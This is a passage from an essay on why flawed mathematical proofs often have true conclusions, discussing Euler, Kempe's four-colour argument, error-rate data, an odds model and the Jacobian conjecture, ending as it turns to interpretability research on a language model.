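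Pólya thinks these checks explain why Euler was right to trust his result. Euler examined the consequences of his product rather than going back over the grounds for it, and he took each success as a reason to believe it. Pólya concludes that a conjecture becomes more credible when we verify a new consequence of it, or when an analogous conjecture becomes more credible. As deduction, arguing from true consequences to the conjecture would be a fallacy, because false claims can also have true consequences. *Is it plausible* (2023), an essay that also discusses Euler and Pólya, lists "inferential fallacy" among the names for this kind of reasoning, alongside "induction" and "experimental confirmation".

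Pólya also shows how such reasoning can fail. He considers the conjecture that in any solid with flat faces, the number of faces plus the number of corners is two more than the number of edges. It holds for a cube (6 + 8 = 12 + 2), for every prism and pyramid, and for endlessly many solids made from them by adding a pyramid to one face. But a picture frame built from four triangular rods has 12 faces, 12 corners and 24 edges, so the conjecture fails. Because it covers infinitely many shapes, it can hold for every shape tested and still fail for a kind nobody has tried. Euler's formula for the sum of reciprocal squares concerns a single number, which his decimals tested directly. They could not rule out a difference beyond the twentieth place, but nothing suggested one.

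By the standard we use for the laws of physics, Euler knew the formula once he had checked it, though he did not yet have a proof and said so. If only a proof gives knowledge in mathematics, he did not know it until 1741, but we don't apply that standard elsewhere. In the preface to *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics*, Pólya holds that all our knowledge outside mathematics and logic consists of conjectures, some of them highly reliable.

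### Reliability

Under reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief's justification depends on whether the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. The believer doesn't need to be able to say why the process works. For example, we trust our memory of breakfast without any theory of memory.

Whether Euler knew the answer before he could prove it depends on how broadly we describe his process, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. Extending rules from finite to infinite sums is unreliable. Pólya illustrates the danger with the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, whose sum is about 0.69. If we double every term and then group the terms with the same denominator, we get the original series back, so the sum seems to equal twice itself. Such regrouping is harmless in a finite sum. But if we describe Euler's process more narrowly, as applying the root rule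 to the sine and its close relatives, it is very reliable, and Hadamard's theorem explains why. Under that description, the process could have given Euler knowledge as soon as he wrote the product down, even though he could not have said what distinguished the sine from e^(x²)·sin x / x.

In his 1980 objection to reliabilism, Laurence BonJour imagines Norman, a reliable clairvoyant with no reason to think that he is one, who comes to believe that the President is in New York. Norman is right, but BonJour thinks he doesn't know it, because his belief is irrational from his own point of view. Euler was in a somewhat similar position before the checks. Unlike Norman, he had something in his favour, the analogy with polynomials, but if he had already tried the ellipse, he also had a reason for distrust. The objection loses its force after the checks, because he then had reasons of his own to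 trust the result. Deriving a formula and then testing it to eighteen decimals is also a reliable process, however we classify the derivation.

### Justification without a correct proof

De Toffoli's fallibilist account of mathematics allows a flawed argument to justify a belief if it is a simil-proof and so looks like a proof to the relevant experts. Euler's 1735 derivation is a poor candidate, since Bernoulli and Cramer doubted it and Euler admitted that he had no demonstration. His integral proof is a much better one, because Pólya reports that mathematicians accepted it as completely rigorous, although Sandifer still finds routine steps to fill in. On this account, Euler's justification by proof dates from the early 1740s, and he would still have been justified then even if an expert later found a gap. A critic might reply that this makes justification too easy for careless communities.

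Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, oppose the Standard View, on which an informal proof justifies a theorem because someone could, with enough work, translate it into a formal proof whose every step follows fixed rules. They argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value, by which they mean its ability to do what mathematicians need proofs to do. A formally correct proof may establish something trivial or teach nobody anything. Proofs with errors may still open up a subject, as Henri Poincaré's error-ridden papers did for topology, where one of his false claims led to the Poincaré conjecture.

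Defenders of the Standard View can answer that an argument counts as a proof only if it succeeds, so Poincaré's failed attempts are not proofs and cannot show what proofs need. Weatherall and Wolfson accept this use of the word but maintain that such attempts contribute to mathematics in the same way as correct arguments do. Defenders can also object that the debate has shifted from justification to usefulness. The reply is that justification comes from the whole process of testing claims, looking for counterexamples and connecting results, and that a finished proof is only one product of this process. Weatherall and Wolfson nevertheless concede that an incorrect proof cannot justify anything by itself, and that satisfactory justification ultimately needs a correct argument.

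Their account describes Euler's work well but does not settle whether he knew the formula in 1735. The derivation was fruitful whether or not it was valid. Ayoub credits it with opening up the theory of infinite products, and it produced a family of new sums. It would have been just as fruitful if Euler had never multiplied his decimal by six and taken the square root, but he would have had much weaker grounds for believing the formula.

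## Kempe's four-colour proof, 1879: a useful method that did not reach its conclusion

Alfred Kempe's claim of 1879 was about every possible map, so he relied on a proof. Checking examples could never have settled the claim, whereas Euler could test his formula against a decimal. Kempe's proof contains a false step, but the theorem is true and most of the rest of his argument is sound.

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map on a plane or sphere so that no two regions sharing a stretch of border match. Regions that meet only at a point may match, and each region must be in one piece. Francis Guthrie asked in 1852 whether four colours are always enough, after noticing that he needed only four for the counties of England. Arthur Cayley revived the question in 1878, and Kempe, a London barrister who had studied under Cayley, published his answer the following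 year.

### The induction

Kempe's argument is essentially a proof by induction, as Sipka explains in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*. Suppose we can four-colour every map with n regions, and we have a map with n + 1. We find a region X with at most five neighbours, remove it, colour the rest, then put X back and look for a colour for it.

Every map has a region with five or fewer neighbours. Rutherford (2026) gives a short proof in *The Four Colour Theorem at Fifty*. The proof puts a dot in each region and draws a line between the dots of neighbouring regions. If there are v dots, e lines and f faces (the areas that the lines mark off, including the outside), then v − e + f = 2. This formula failed for Pólya's picture frame, but it holds for any connected network on a plane. With three or more dots, each face has at least three sides and each line is a side of at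 most two faces, so 3f ≤ 2e. Combining the two gives e ≤ 3v − 6. But if every region had six or more neighbours, there would be at least 6v/2 = 3v lines, which is more than 3v − 6.

If X's neighbours use three colours or fewer, X can take an unused colour. The hard case is when X has four or five neighbours that use all four colours.

### Four neighbours

Suppose the neighbours, in order around X, are A (red), B (blue), C (green) and D (yellow). Starting at A, we collect every region we can reach by moving only through red and green regions. Mathematicians now call this collection a Kempe chain. We can swap red and green throughout the chain without creating a clash, because every coloured region bordering it is blue or yellow, since a red or green one would already belong to it.

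If C is not in A's chain, the swap turns A green and leaves C green. Red is then free for X.

If C is in the chain, the swap only exchanges the colours of A and C, so it does not free a colour for X. But the chain then forms a ring with X that separates B from D. The blue-yellow chain that starts at B cannot pass through the ring's red and green regions, so it does not reach D. Swapping the colours in that chain turns B yellow, leaves D yellow and frees blue for X.

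This part of the proof is correct. It depends on the map being flat, as any correct proof must, because the theorem is false on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A ring of regions on a torus need not separate B from D. Dirac, in *Percy John Heawood*, reproduces a map of seven regions on a torus in which each borders the other six, so it needs seven colours. A correct explanation of the dice must similarly depend on the dice being fair, but Newton's did not.

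### Five neighbours

With five neighbours and four colours, one colour appears twice. If the two matching neighbours are next to each other, a single swap is enough, much as before. Otherwise, we can label the neighbours, in order, A (blue), B (red), C (green), D (yellow) and E (red). If A's blue-green chain does not reach C, or its blue-yellow chain does not reach D, one swap frees blue.

In the remaining case, A's chains reach both C and D, which gives two rings through X. The blue-green ring stops B's red-yellow chain from reaching D. The blue-yellow ring stops E's red-green chain from reaching C. Kempe therefore swapped the colours in both chains. He expected this to turn B yellow and E green, leave A, C and D unchanged, and so free red for X.

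Each swap is valid on its own, but colouring X requires both, and the first can invalidate the second. Swapping B's chain turns some yellow regions red, and if one of them is part of the blue-yellow ring, the ring is broken. E's red-green chain can then pass through the gap. The lecture notes *The Four-Colour Theorem* point out that this can happen when the two rings meet again somewhere beyond A.

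A map with nine regions is enough to show it. Let A, B, C, D and E surround X, each bordering the next, and add three more regions:

- F borders A, B, C, G and H
- G borders A, E, F and H
- H borders C, D, E, F and G

| Region | At the start | After swapping B's chain, then E's | After swapping E's chain, then B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | blue | blue | blue |
| B | red | yellow | yellow |
| C | green | red | green |
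| D | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| E | red | green | green |
| F | yellow | green | red |
| G | green | red | yellow |
| H | blue | blue | blue |
| X | none yet | no colour free | red |

At the start, A–G–H–C is a blue-green chain and A–F–H–D is a blue-yellow one, so this is Kempe's last case. B's red-yellow chain is just B and F, and E's red-green chain is just E and G. If we swap both at once, F and G, which share a border, both turn red. If we swap B's chain first, F turns red and connects E's chain to C, so the second swap turns C red and X still has neighbours of all four colours. Swapping E's chain first happens to work.

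*How false is Kempe's proof of the Four Color Theorem?* (Gethner, Kallichanda and colleagues, 2009) uses this map, the Fritsch graph, to prove that the order of the swaps can matter. On other maps both orders fail. Kempe's claim that the two swaps always remove both reds is therefore false, so his error is not a gap that further justification could fill.

### What Heawood refuted and what he saved

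Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, found the error in 1890, eleven years after Kempe published the proof. He drew a map of 25 regions on which, he wrote, "either transposition prevents the other from being of any avail". Heawood's map can be coloured with four colours, so it is a counterexample to Kempe's argument but not to the theorem. Kempe tried to repair the proof and could not.

In the same paper, Heawood proved that five colours are always enough. Kempe's method gives a quick proof of this. With five colours available, X is a problem only if it has five neighbours of five different colours. We can then apply the four-neighbour argument to A, B, C and D, and E keeps the fifth colour, which the swap does not involve. This takes only one swap, so there is no second swap for it to interfere with.

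Textbooks often credit Heawood with this proof, but according to Dirac, Heawood's 1890 paper gives a different one. Five regions on a plane cannot all border one another, so two of X's neighbours do not touch. We can merge those two with X into one region, colour the smaller map with five colours, and then separate the three regions again. The two neighbours now share a colour, so at most four colours surround X.

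Whichever proof Heawood used, the five-colour theorem can be proved with Kempe's chain argument, so Kempe's paper contained nearly everything needed for a correct proof of a weaker theorem. It is weaker in the logical sense, since any map that can be coloured with four colours can also be coloured with five, although Rutherford prefers to call it "genuinely independent" and it does have its own proofs.

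Kempe's valid steps also prove a good deal about what a counterexample to the four-colour theorem would look like, though they don't prove that none exists. If any map needs five colours, take one with as few regions as possible. The four-neighbour argument shows that each of its regions has at least five neighbours. A count based on Euler's formula, which Wilson (2016) sets out in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, then shows that at least twelve regions have exactly five.

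### The proof of 1976

Later mathematicians kept Kempe's plan and looked for a list of configurations, or small groups of regions, with two properties. The list must be unavoidable, meaning every map contains at least one of the configurations. Each configuration must be reducible, meaning any four-colouring of the rest of the map can be extended to it, if necessary after some recolouring. A list with both properties proves the theorem, because a smallest counterexample would have to contain one of the configurations, but it cannot contain a reducible one.

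Kempe's own list consisted of single regions with two, three, four or five neighbours. The list is unavoidable, and he proved that the first three items are reducible. He used the two swaps to try to prove the same for a region with five neighbours.

Kempe's successors replaced the single five-neighbour region with larger groups of regions. In 1913 George Birkhoff showed that a diamond of four regions, each with five neighbours, is reducible. Six regions surround the diamond, and there are 31 essentially different ways to colour them. Sixteen of these colourings extend directly to the diamond, and Kempe swaps convert the other fifteen into colourings that do.

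Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, with help from John Koch, completed such a list in 1976, using about 1,200 hours of computer time. They tested some 2,000 configurations for reducibility. In 1989 they wrote that Kempe's argument contained "most of the basic ideas that eventually led to the correct proof". Georges Gonthier later verified a simplified version of the proof with a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step.

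### Kempe's argument as a computer program

Kempe's proof also gives a procedure for colouring maps, and Gethner and colleagues measured how often it fails. Five teams independently wrote programs to carry it out. The order in which a program removes and restores regions depends on how they are numbered, so the procedure may succeed on a map under one numbering and fail under another. Each team tried all 362,880 numberings for maps with nine regions, and at least that many random numberings for larger maps.

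They tested the method on five maps where it was already known to fail under some numbering, and on four based on regular solids such as the cube. It never failed on those four. The table gives the results for the other five, along with those of a randomized version of the method.

| Map | Regions | Failure rate across the teams | Average | Randomized version got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fritsch | 9 | 3.6–14.1% | 11.8% | 3.6% |
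| Soifer | 9 | 0.5–1.9% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Poussin | 15 | 0.01–0.6% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Errera | 17 | 3.4–10.9% | 7.9% | 9.3% |
| Heawood | 25 | 0.4–7.2% | 2.4% | 4.8% |

These rates depend partly on the programming. All five teams tried the same numberings of the Fritsch map, yet their failure rates differed by a factor of four. One team tried the two swaps in only one order, so it had some failures that the other order would have avoided. The maps are also unrepresentative, since mathematicians chose them for causing trouble. The method always succeeds on maps with eight regions or fewer.

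In April 1975, Martin Gardner published, as an April Fool's hoax, a map that he claimed needed five colours. Wagon reports in *A Machine Resolution of a Four-Color Hoax* that Kempe's original method also coloured this map with four, without getting stuck.

However, a high success rate on small maps is weak evidence of a high rate on large ones. About 90% of numberings work for the Errera map, so if one fails, we can choose another at random. But Wagon points out that with thirty separate copies of that map, the numbering must succeed on all thirty at once, and only about 4% of numberings would do so.

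Irving Kittell had suggested a better remedy in 1935. When both orders fail, his variant keeps swapping chains between randomly chosen neighbours of X, including swaps that cannot free a colour themselves but may allow a later swap to do so. Gethner and colleagues added this to their randomized version, which also chose at random which of Kempe's two swaps to try first. The last column of the table shows how often that program needed Kittell's swaps. Random choices alone did not reliably help, since the program got stuck more often than the teams' average on three of the five maps. But Kittell's swaps resolved every case in 500 runs on each of ten maps. Eleven or fewer swaps were usually enough, though two regions of the Errera map sometimes needed more than seventy.

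Hutchinson and Wagon conjectured in *Kempe Revisited* (1998) that Kittell's variant always finishes, but nobody had proved it. To guarantee a colouring, mathematicians rely on later proofs that build on the 1976 one. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) gives an algorithm that always colours a map of n regions, in time roughly proportional to n log n.

### Did Kempe know the theorem?

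Kempe got the four-neighbour case right not by luck but because he understood why a swap is safe and why a ring separates two neighbours. The same understanding explains why the proof of the five-colour theorem is correct and why the program succeeds on most numberings.

Someone colouring an atlas can tolerate a method that fails one time in ten, because they can renumber the regions and try again. But Kempe claimed that every map is four-colourable, and a proof of that cannot have any exceptions. Without the false step, his paper does not rule out a map that needs five colours and whose regions each have at least five neighbours. Mathematicians took that possibility seriously for a long time, and in the 1960s E. F. Moore was still constructing maps that avoided every known reducible configuration, hoping that one would need a fifth colour.

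The method's success in colouring so many maps is some evidence for the theorem, as Euler's successful checks were for his formula, but Kempe did not offer it. Sipka notes that all sixteen diagrams in Kempe's paper are fairly simple and that none shows the argument working on a non-trivial map. Even a long run of successes would have been weaker evidence than the decimal places Euler checked. By 1968 Oystein Ore and Joel Stemple had proved the theorem for every map with up to 40 regions, but infinitely many larger maps remained.

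Klein's defence of knowledge from a falsehood applies to Euler, who had separate evidence for the true claim behind his false rule, but not to Kempe. Kempe's false claim implies that we can always recolour the map to free a colour for X. This is true, but it is the very part of the four-colour theorem he had failed to prove, and he had no other evidence for it. On De Toffoli's account, he may still have been justified in believing the theorem while his argument looked like a proof to the experts. Even so, he would have been lucky that no map in the case he missed needs five colours.

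## How often flawed proofs have true conclusions, and why

Newton, Euler and Kempe each gave a flawed argument for a true statement. Historians could find three such cases even if most flawed proofs led to false conclusions, so these cases don't show how common the pattern is.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern collects many more cases in the essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* and sums them up as "although the proofs are usually wrong, the results are usually right". Gwern finds this surprising because when psychologists repeat a badly designed study with better methods, the effect typically shrinks and sometimes reverses.

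Ralph Boas saw a lot of new mathematics as executive editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, which publishes short reviews of new papers. According to the mathematician Richard Hamming, Boas said that most of the new results were true but the proofs were "perhaps half the time plain wrong". If "most" means 95 in 100 and half the proofs were wrong, at least 45 of every 50 wrong proofs had true conclusions.

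Gwern also quotes a story told by the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota. When German publishers planned a collected edition of David Hilbert's papers, they found so many errors that they hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them. Over three years, she fixed every mistake without major changes to the theorems, except in one late paper that claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis. This hypothesis says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Logicians later showed that the usual axioms can neither prove nor refute it.

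Gwern admits that this evidence is anecdotal. Boas's remark is an impression that someone else published, and Hilbert was one of the best mathematicians of his time, so his mistakes may have been unusually easy to repair.

### One reviewer's count

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport tried to count. George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, read papers carefully before reviewing them for *Mathematical Reviews*, and Lamport went through his reviews looking for reported errors. He counted a false statement in a proof or result as an error if the author had believed it, which excludes misprints. Lamport (2019), in *Errors in Proofs*, gives these figures:

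| | First 51 reviews | All 84 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an error | 17 | 28 |
| Reported an incorrect result | 8 | 11 |
| Reported an error but no incorrect result | 9 | 17 |

Lamport published the figures partly to correct his earlier statement, made in talks, that about a third of published papers contained incorrect theorems. He should have said incorrect proofs or theorems.

By this count, a flawed paper is only slightly more likely than not to have true results. The proportion is 9 in 17 for the first batch and 17 in 28 overall, well below the 45 in 50 that Boas's remark might suggest. Even these proportions may be too high, because they include as true every result that Bergman did not report as false.

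However, a paper may contain several theorems and counts as incorrect if one of them is false, so the share of false theorems could be much lower than the share of incorrect papers. Two of the eight papers with incorrect results were wrong because they relied on errors in other papers in the same batch.

All the papers were in Bergman's own area, mostly ring theory. Lamport sees no reason to expect other fields to differ much, but Bernstein, in *The error rate of algorithm analyses* (2025), thinks such reasons are easy to imagine. For example, ring theory papers might be less careful than others, or editors might have sent Bergman an unusual selection. Lamport calls the data "meager" in his later report, *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (2022).

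Careful reviews are better evidence of error rates than published corrections. Bernstein cites a 2013 survey in which well under 1% of papers in almost every area of mathematics had a published correction. Either Bergman's field was exceptionally error-prone, or most errors go uncorrected because nobody reads the papers as carefully as he did.

### The odds formula

Suppose we learn that someone has published a flawed proof of a statement, and we want to know how likely the statement is to be true. The answer depends on how likely it was before we learned about the proof, and on whether true or false statements attract flawed proofs more often:

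odds of truth given a flawed proof = prior odds of truth × (flawed-proof rate for true statements ÷ flawed-proof rate for false statements)

The flawed-proof rate is the share of statements for which someone publishes a flawed proof. Odds of 9 to 1 mean a probability of 90%.

Suppose mathematicians try to prove 1,000 statements, of which 900 are true and 100 are false. If they publish flawed proofs of 10% of each kind, there will be 90 flawed proofs of true statements and 10 of false ones. So 90% of the flawed proofs have true conclusions, the same share as in the original list. This doesn't require any hidden skill at proving things, because someone who picked statements from the list at random and attached nonsense to each would also be right about 90% of the time.

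Authors may have skill that their written proofs don't show, which would raise the ratio. For example, they may often sense that something is wrong when a statement is false, and set the paper aside. If this cuts the flawed-proof rate for false statements to a third of the rate for true ones, the ratio is 3, and the odds that a flawed proof has a true conclusion rise from 9:1 to 27:1. The table shows the percentage of flawed proofs with true conclusions under several assumptions.

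| Share of attempted statements that are true | Ratio ½ | Ratio 1 | Ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 96% |
| 99% | 98% | 99% | 99.7% |

A prior of 90% with a ratio of 1 gives a higher share of true conclusions than a prior of 50% with a ratio of 3. So we cannot infer hidden skill from a high share of true conclusions unless we know what share of the statements were true to begin with.

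The ratio can also fall below 1, because every proof of a false statement is flawed, while a true statement may get a sound proof, after which few people try again. Lamport's count illustrates this if we consider published papers instead of attempted statements. Of the first 51 papers, 43 had no reported false result and 8 did, so the prior odds are 43 to 8. Nine of the 43 had flawed proofs, as did all eight of the others, so the ratio is 9/43. Multiplying 43/8 by 9/43 gives odds of 9 to 8, or a 53% chance that a paper with a flawed proof has no reported false result.

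### Where good priors come from

Mathematicians rarely choose statements to prove at random. A reader's comment on the blog post *what is the error rate for published mathematical proofs* (2013) quotes advice to satisfy oneself that a theorem is true before starting to prove it. Euler had calculated a decimal approximation of his sum before he derived its exact value, and his successes with related sums made the product he used in the derivation more credible.

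The mathematician Terence Tao, in a comment that Gwern reproduces, lists several ways to gather such support. A conjecture gains credibility if it holds in difficult special cases, if someone proves a similar conjecture, or if its surprising consequences are true wherever anyone can check them. Repeated failures to disprove it may also count if they seem to run into the same hidden obstacle. Tao warns that numerical evidence is weak when a false conjecture would have passed the same tests.

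This kind of support can explain why a proof with no sound reasoning has a true conclusion. It can also make proofs worse because, as the same blog comment points out, mathematicians who already believe a result are less likely to check the proof closely. If their beliefs are usually right, this carelessness mostly produces flawed proofs of true statements, which also raises the ratio.

Cryptography is a useful comparison because examples give less help there. A participant in the forum thread *I'm curious, why are mathematicians sloppier than others?* notes that several respected researchers have published security proofs for codes whose conclusions turned out to be false, and asks why wrong steps in mathematics so often lead to correct conclusions. Bernstein describes one such case, involving a disk encryption method called XCB. A refereed 2007 paper claimed to prove that breaking XCB was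 as hard as breaking the cipher inside it. A later refereed paper found a flaw and an attack on disk blocks of unusual lengths, but offered a new security theorem for normal lengths. In October 2024, two more papers presented fast attacks on normal lengths as well.

A thousand failed attacks on a new scheme are weaker evidence for its security than matching decimals were for Euler's formula, because an attacker needs only one method that nobody has tried. The prior odds that a security claim is true are therefore probably lower. Attackers also have strong reasons to look for a counterexample. We can't infer from this how often flawed security proofs have false conclusions, and Bernstein argues that nobody has good evidence on the error rate.

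### Unwritten reasoning and trained intuition

Gwern suggests that mathematicians may carry out rigorous proofs subconsciously and then write them down badly. If so, a mathematician who hears of a mistake should often be able to repair it quickly, because they already have a sound argument. Newton could have repaired his by pointing to his calculation. But Kempe tried to repair his proof and failed, so he can't have had a complete proof in mind.

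Rota recalls that while he was in hospital after eye surgery, his colleague Joni read one of his manuscripts and told him that every statement in it contained a mistake. She corrected them all, and they published the paper. Her success shows that his ideas were good enough to repair, but it doesn't show that he had a hidden proof. She, not Rota, found the corrections, and if every statement was wrong, some of the claims presumably had to change too.

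A weaker suggestion of Gwern's is that mathematicians have reliable rules of thumb, learned from long experience in one area. These rules could help them choose which statements to try and avoid false ones, without supplying a proof. The mathematician Barry Mazur gives a possible example in a letter that David Mumford forwarded to a mailing list (Mumford and Mazur, 1994). An Italian mathematician named Morin claimed to have proved that all smooth cubic fourfolds, a family of four-dimensional shapes, have a certain simple description. Mazur and Joe Harris realized immediately that the paper must be wrong, and a student of Harris's found the error. Gino Fano had often cited the correct parts of the paper in an article of his own, but Mazur says he seems to have avoided the faulty part entirely.

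Fano may have sensed the error, or he may not have needed that part. If he did sense it, that kind of judgement would keep a false result from spreading even when nobody publishes a correction.

The mathematician David Bessis offers an explanation of why mathematics survives its errors in his book *Mathematica*, which presents mathematics as a way of training intuition. In his view, mathematicians form mental pictures of what they study and use formal writing to find and correct errors in them. A written proof is then partly a report of what its author has come to see. The proof can contain a mistake even when the picture is right, and someone else who shares the picture can often fix the faulty step.

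This account explains Rota's manuscript better than the idea of a hidden proof does, because Joni needed only to understand the ideas. If Kempe's picture did not include chains that meet again, the account also explains how he could be right about single chains and wrong about two swaps at once. But a picture that makes most simple cases clear can mislead about the rest, so the account predicts good results only where the picture fits.

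Trained judgement can fail when a pattern stops. In the 1970s and 1980s mathematicians found examples of an unusual kind of manifold, a many-dimensional shape, in dimensions 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62. Each number is two less than a power of 2, and many experts expected the pattern to continue and built many conjectures on that assumption. In 2009 Michael Hopkins, Michael Hill and Douglas Ravenel proved that no such manifolds exist in dimension 254 or above. Victor Snaith had published a book on the subject a few weeks earlier, and he warned in the preface that it might turn out to be about things that do not exist.

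### Statements that change, and errors that nobody remembers

Sometimes a theorem counts as true only because someone changed its statement after finding a mistake. In 1887 Paul Mansion's textbook claimed, in effect, that if two functions f and g satisfy fg′ − f′g = 0 everywhere, where ′ marks a derivative (rate of change), then one is a constant multiple of the other. Two years later Giuseppe Peano gave the counterexample f = x² and g = x|x|, where |x| is x without its sign. Here f′ = 2x and g′ = 2|x|, so fg′ − f′g = 2x²|x| − 2x²|x| = 0. But g equals f for positive x and −f for negative x, so neither function is a constant multiple of the other.

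Mansion's claim becomes true if we restrict it to functions given by convergent power series, which excludes x|x|. A historian could therefore say that the theorem survived, even though Mansion's original statement was false. Whether we judge the original statement or the corrected one also affects the stories about Hilbert and Rota. Gwern notes that when later mathematicians made early calculus rigorous, they recovered its results, but sometimes with important qualifications.

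Other statements stay undecided. Bernstein mentions a 1999 paper in the *Annals of Mathematics* whose author withdrew it in 2007, writing "We do not know if Theorem A is true." Leaving such cases out of a count could bias it either way, depending on whether the statements turn out to be true.

In November 1994, people on a mailing list for those who wanted computers to check all of mathematics argued about selection. *Errors in the Literature* (Schroeppel, 1994) reports that Lyle Burkhead had asked for a theorem that mathematicians had published, accepted and used in further work before finding it false, and that nobody had given him one. When others offered the four-colour theorem and Dehn's lemma, he replied that both were true and only the proofs were wrong. Another participant suggested that people don't remember false proofs of falsehoods.

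Mazur thought that this objection missed Burkhead's question. Burkhead wanted a false theorem on which others had built, and a theory that collapsed should be hard to forget. But Mazur agreed that papers contain plenty of isolated errors, and pointed out that mathematicians forget most work, good and bad. The objection is therefore serious when we ask how often flawed proofs have true conclusions. We still know of Kempe's paper because the four-colour theorem is famous, while a flawed proof of a false lemma may have been forgotten along with the lemma.

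A different selection effect works in the opposite direction. A single counterexample to a false statement shows that every proof of it is flawed, even if nobody has read them. A true statement has no counterexamples, so someone has to find the bad step in a flawed proof of it. Suppose that, of the 100 flawed proofs in the earlier illustration, counterexamples expose 8 of the 10 with false conclusions, and careful readers catch 18 of the 90 with true ones. We would then know of 26 flawed proofs, and 69% of them would have true conclusions, compared with 90% of all 100.

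Lamport's count largely avoids the bias from memory, since Bergman reviewed papers whether or not anyone would remember them. It may still have the other bias, because even a careful reviewer can spot a false result more easily than a subtle gap in the proof of a true one.

### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

Mumford (1994) answered Burkhead with the example of the Italian school of algebraic geometry, whose good judgement did not last. Algebraic geometry studies the curves, surfaces and higher-dimensional shapes that polynomial equations define. Mumford writes that the Italian school produced extremely good and deep results for about fifty years and then "went to pieces".

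Mumford tells its history through three people. Guido Castelnuovo was completely rigorous. As far as Mumford knew, Federigo Enriques never published anything false, but Enriques openly acknowledged that some of his proofs did not cover every case. The omitted cases often involved highly irregular shapes, which later turned out to be central to the subject. Francesco Severi began with brilliant and correct discoveries, but in the 1930s and 1940s he published books that Mumford describes as "full of garbage".

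One of Severi's false theorems fits familiar cases but fails just beyond them. In 1946 he claimed that a surface of degree n in three-dimensional space has at most n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 − 4 nodes. The degree is the highest total power in the surface's equation, and a node is a point where the surface looks like two cones meeting at their tips.

| Degree | Severi's limit | Largest possible number of nodes |
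|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 31 | 31 |
| 6 | 52 | 65 |

The formula gives the right limit for degrees 4 and 5. Beniamino Segre, another Italian geometer, pointed out that the general claim is false, and Wolf Barth later constructed a surface of degree 6 with 65 nodes.

In the odds formula, the school's early success justified a high prior for its claims, so a reader could reasonably trust an Enriques theorem despite an incomplete proof. By Severi's later years the prior had fallen, but readers elsewhere could not easily tell. Mumford says the rest of the world noticed nothing at first, then became increasingly sceptical and was unsure which results had been proved. Oscar Zariski and André Weil led the rebuilding of the subject in the 1940s and 1950s.

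Mumford blames bad habits and, in Severi's case, a dictatorial temperament. Or the later problems may have been too unlike the ones on which the school had trained its intuition. The two causes could have combined, since a group that stops checking irregular cases also stops finding out when its intuition fails on them.

### The Jacobian conjecture

For a long time nobody knew whether the flawed proofs of the Jacobian conjecture had a true conclusion. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which compute the coordinates of a new point from those of an old one by addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks the space near each point. If it isn't zero at a point, the map can be reversed close to that point. The conjecture says that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map.

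According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), Ludwig Kraus proposed a version of the Jacobian conjecture in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller gave it its current form in 1939. According to comments quoted by Gwern, Segre, who had corrected Severi, later produced three flawed proofs, and Claude Chevalley accepted a wrong proof in a review. *The Jacobian conjecture* (Bass, Connell and Wright, 1982) discusses the errors in several published attempts.

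In the 1960s Anatoli Vitushkin refuted the known proofs by logical analogy. He constructed a map that was not polynomial, had a determinant that was never zero, and could not be reversed. A simple example of such a map sends (x, y) to (eˣ, ye⁻ˣ), where x and y are complex numbers. Its determinant is eˣ × e⁻ˣ = 1 everywhere. But adding 2πi to x changes neither eˣ nor e⁻ˣ, so different points land in the same place and the map can't be reversed. Any proof that uses only the determinant, and never the fact that the map is polynomial, must therefore be wrong. Like the weighted dice in Newton's case, Vitushkin's map left the original conclusion undecided.

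In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in three dimensions. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Tao explains the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, the last coordinate is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and the others are almost as quick to check. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the example with a proof assistant in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension.

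Finding the example was much harder than checking it. For a map of this degree, the determinant can have up to 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them must vanish. Tao points out that this is far more than the number of adjustable coefficients in the map. A blind search was therefore very unlikely to succeed, so earlier failures to find a counterexample were weaker evidence for the conjecture than they might have seemed.

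A 90% prior allows for one false conclusion in ten, so a single one is compatible with it. But the prior for this conjecture may have been lower. An encyclopedia article written before the refutation cites the specialist Arno van den Essen as saying that some people suspected the conjecture was false for large numbers of variables, though they had no compelling evidence. The many failed proofs also shouldn't have made anyone more confident that it was true. If people publish flawed proofs of true and false statements at the same rate, learning that one has been published doesn't change the odds that the statement is true.

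The counterexample shows that every proof of the conjecture for three or more variables is flawed. It does not apply to proofs limited to two variables, the case described in one of the comments Gwern quotes. That case was still open when Tao wrote, so flawed proofs of it may still have a true conclusion.

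## Model answers produced by a process the trace does not describe

Historians studying how Newton or Kempe arrived at an answer have only letters and papers. Researchers studying a language model can examine its internal calculations as well as the text it writes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

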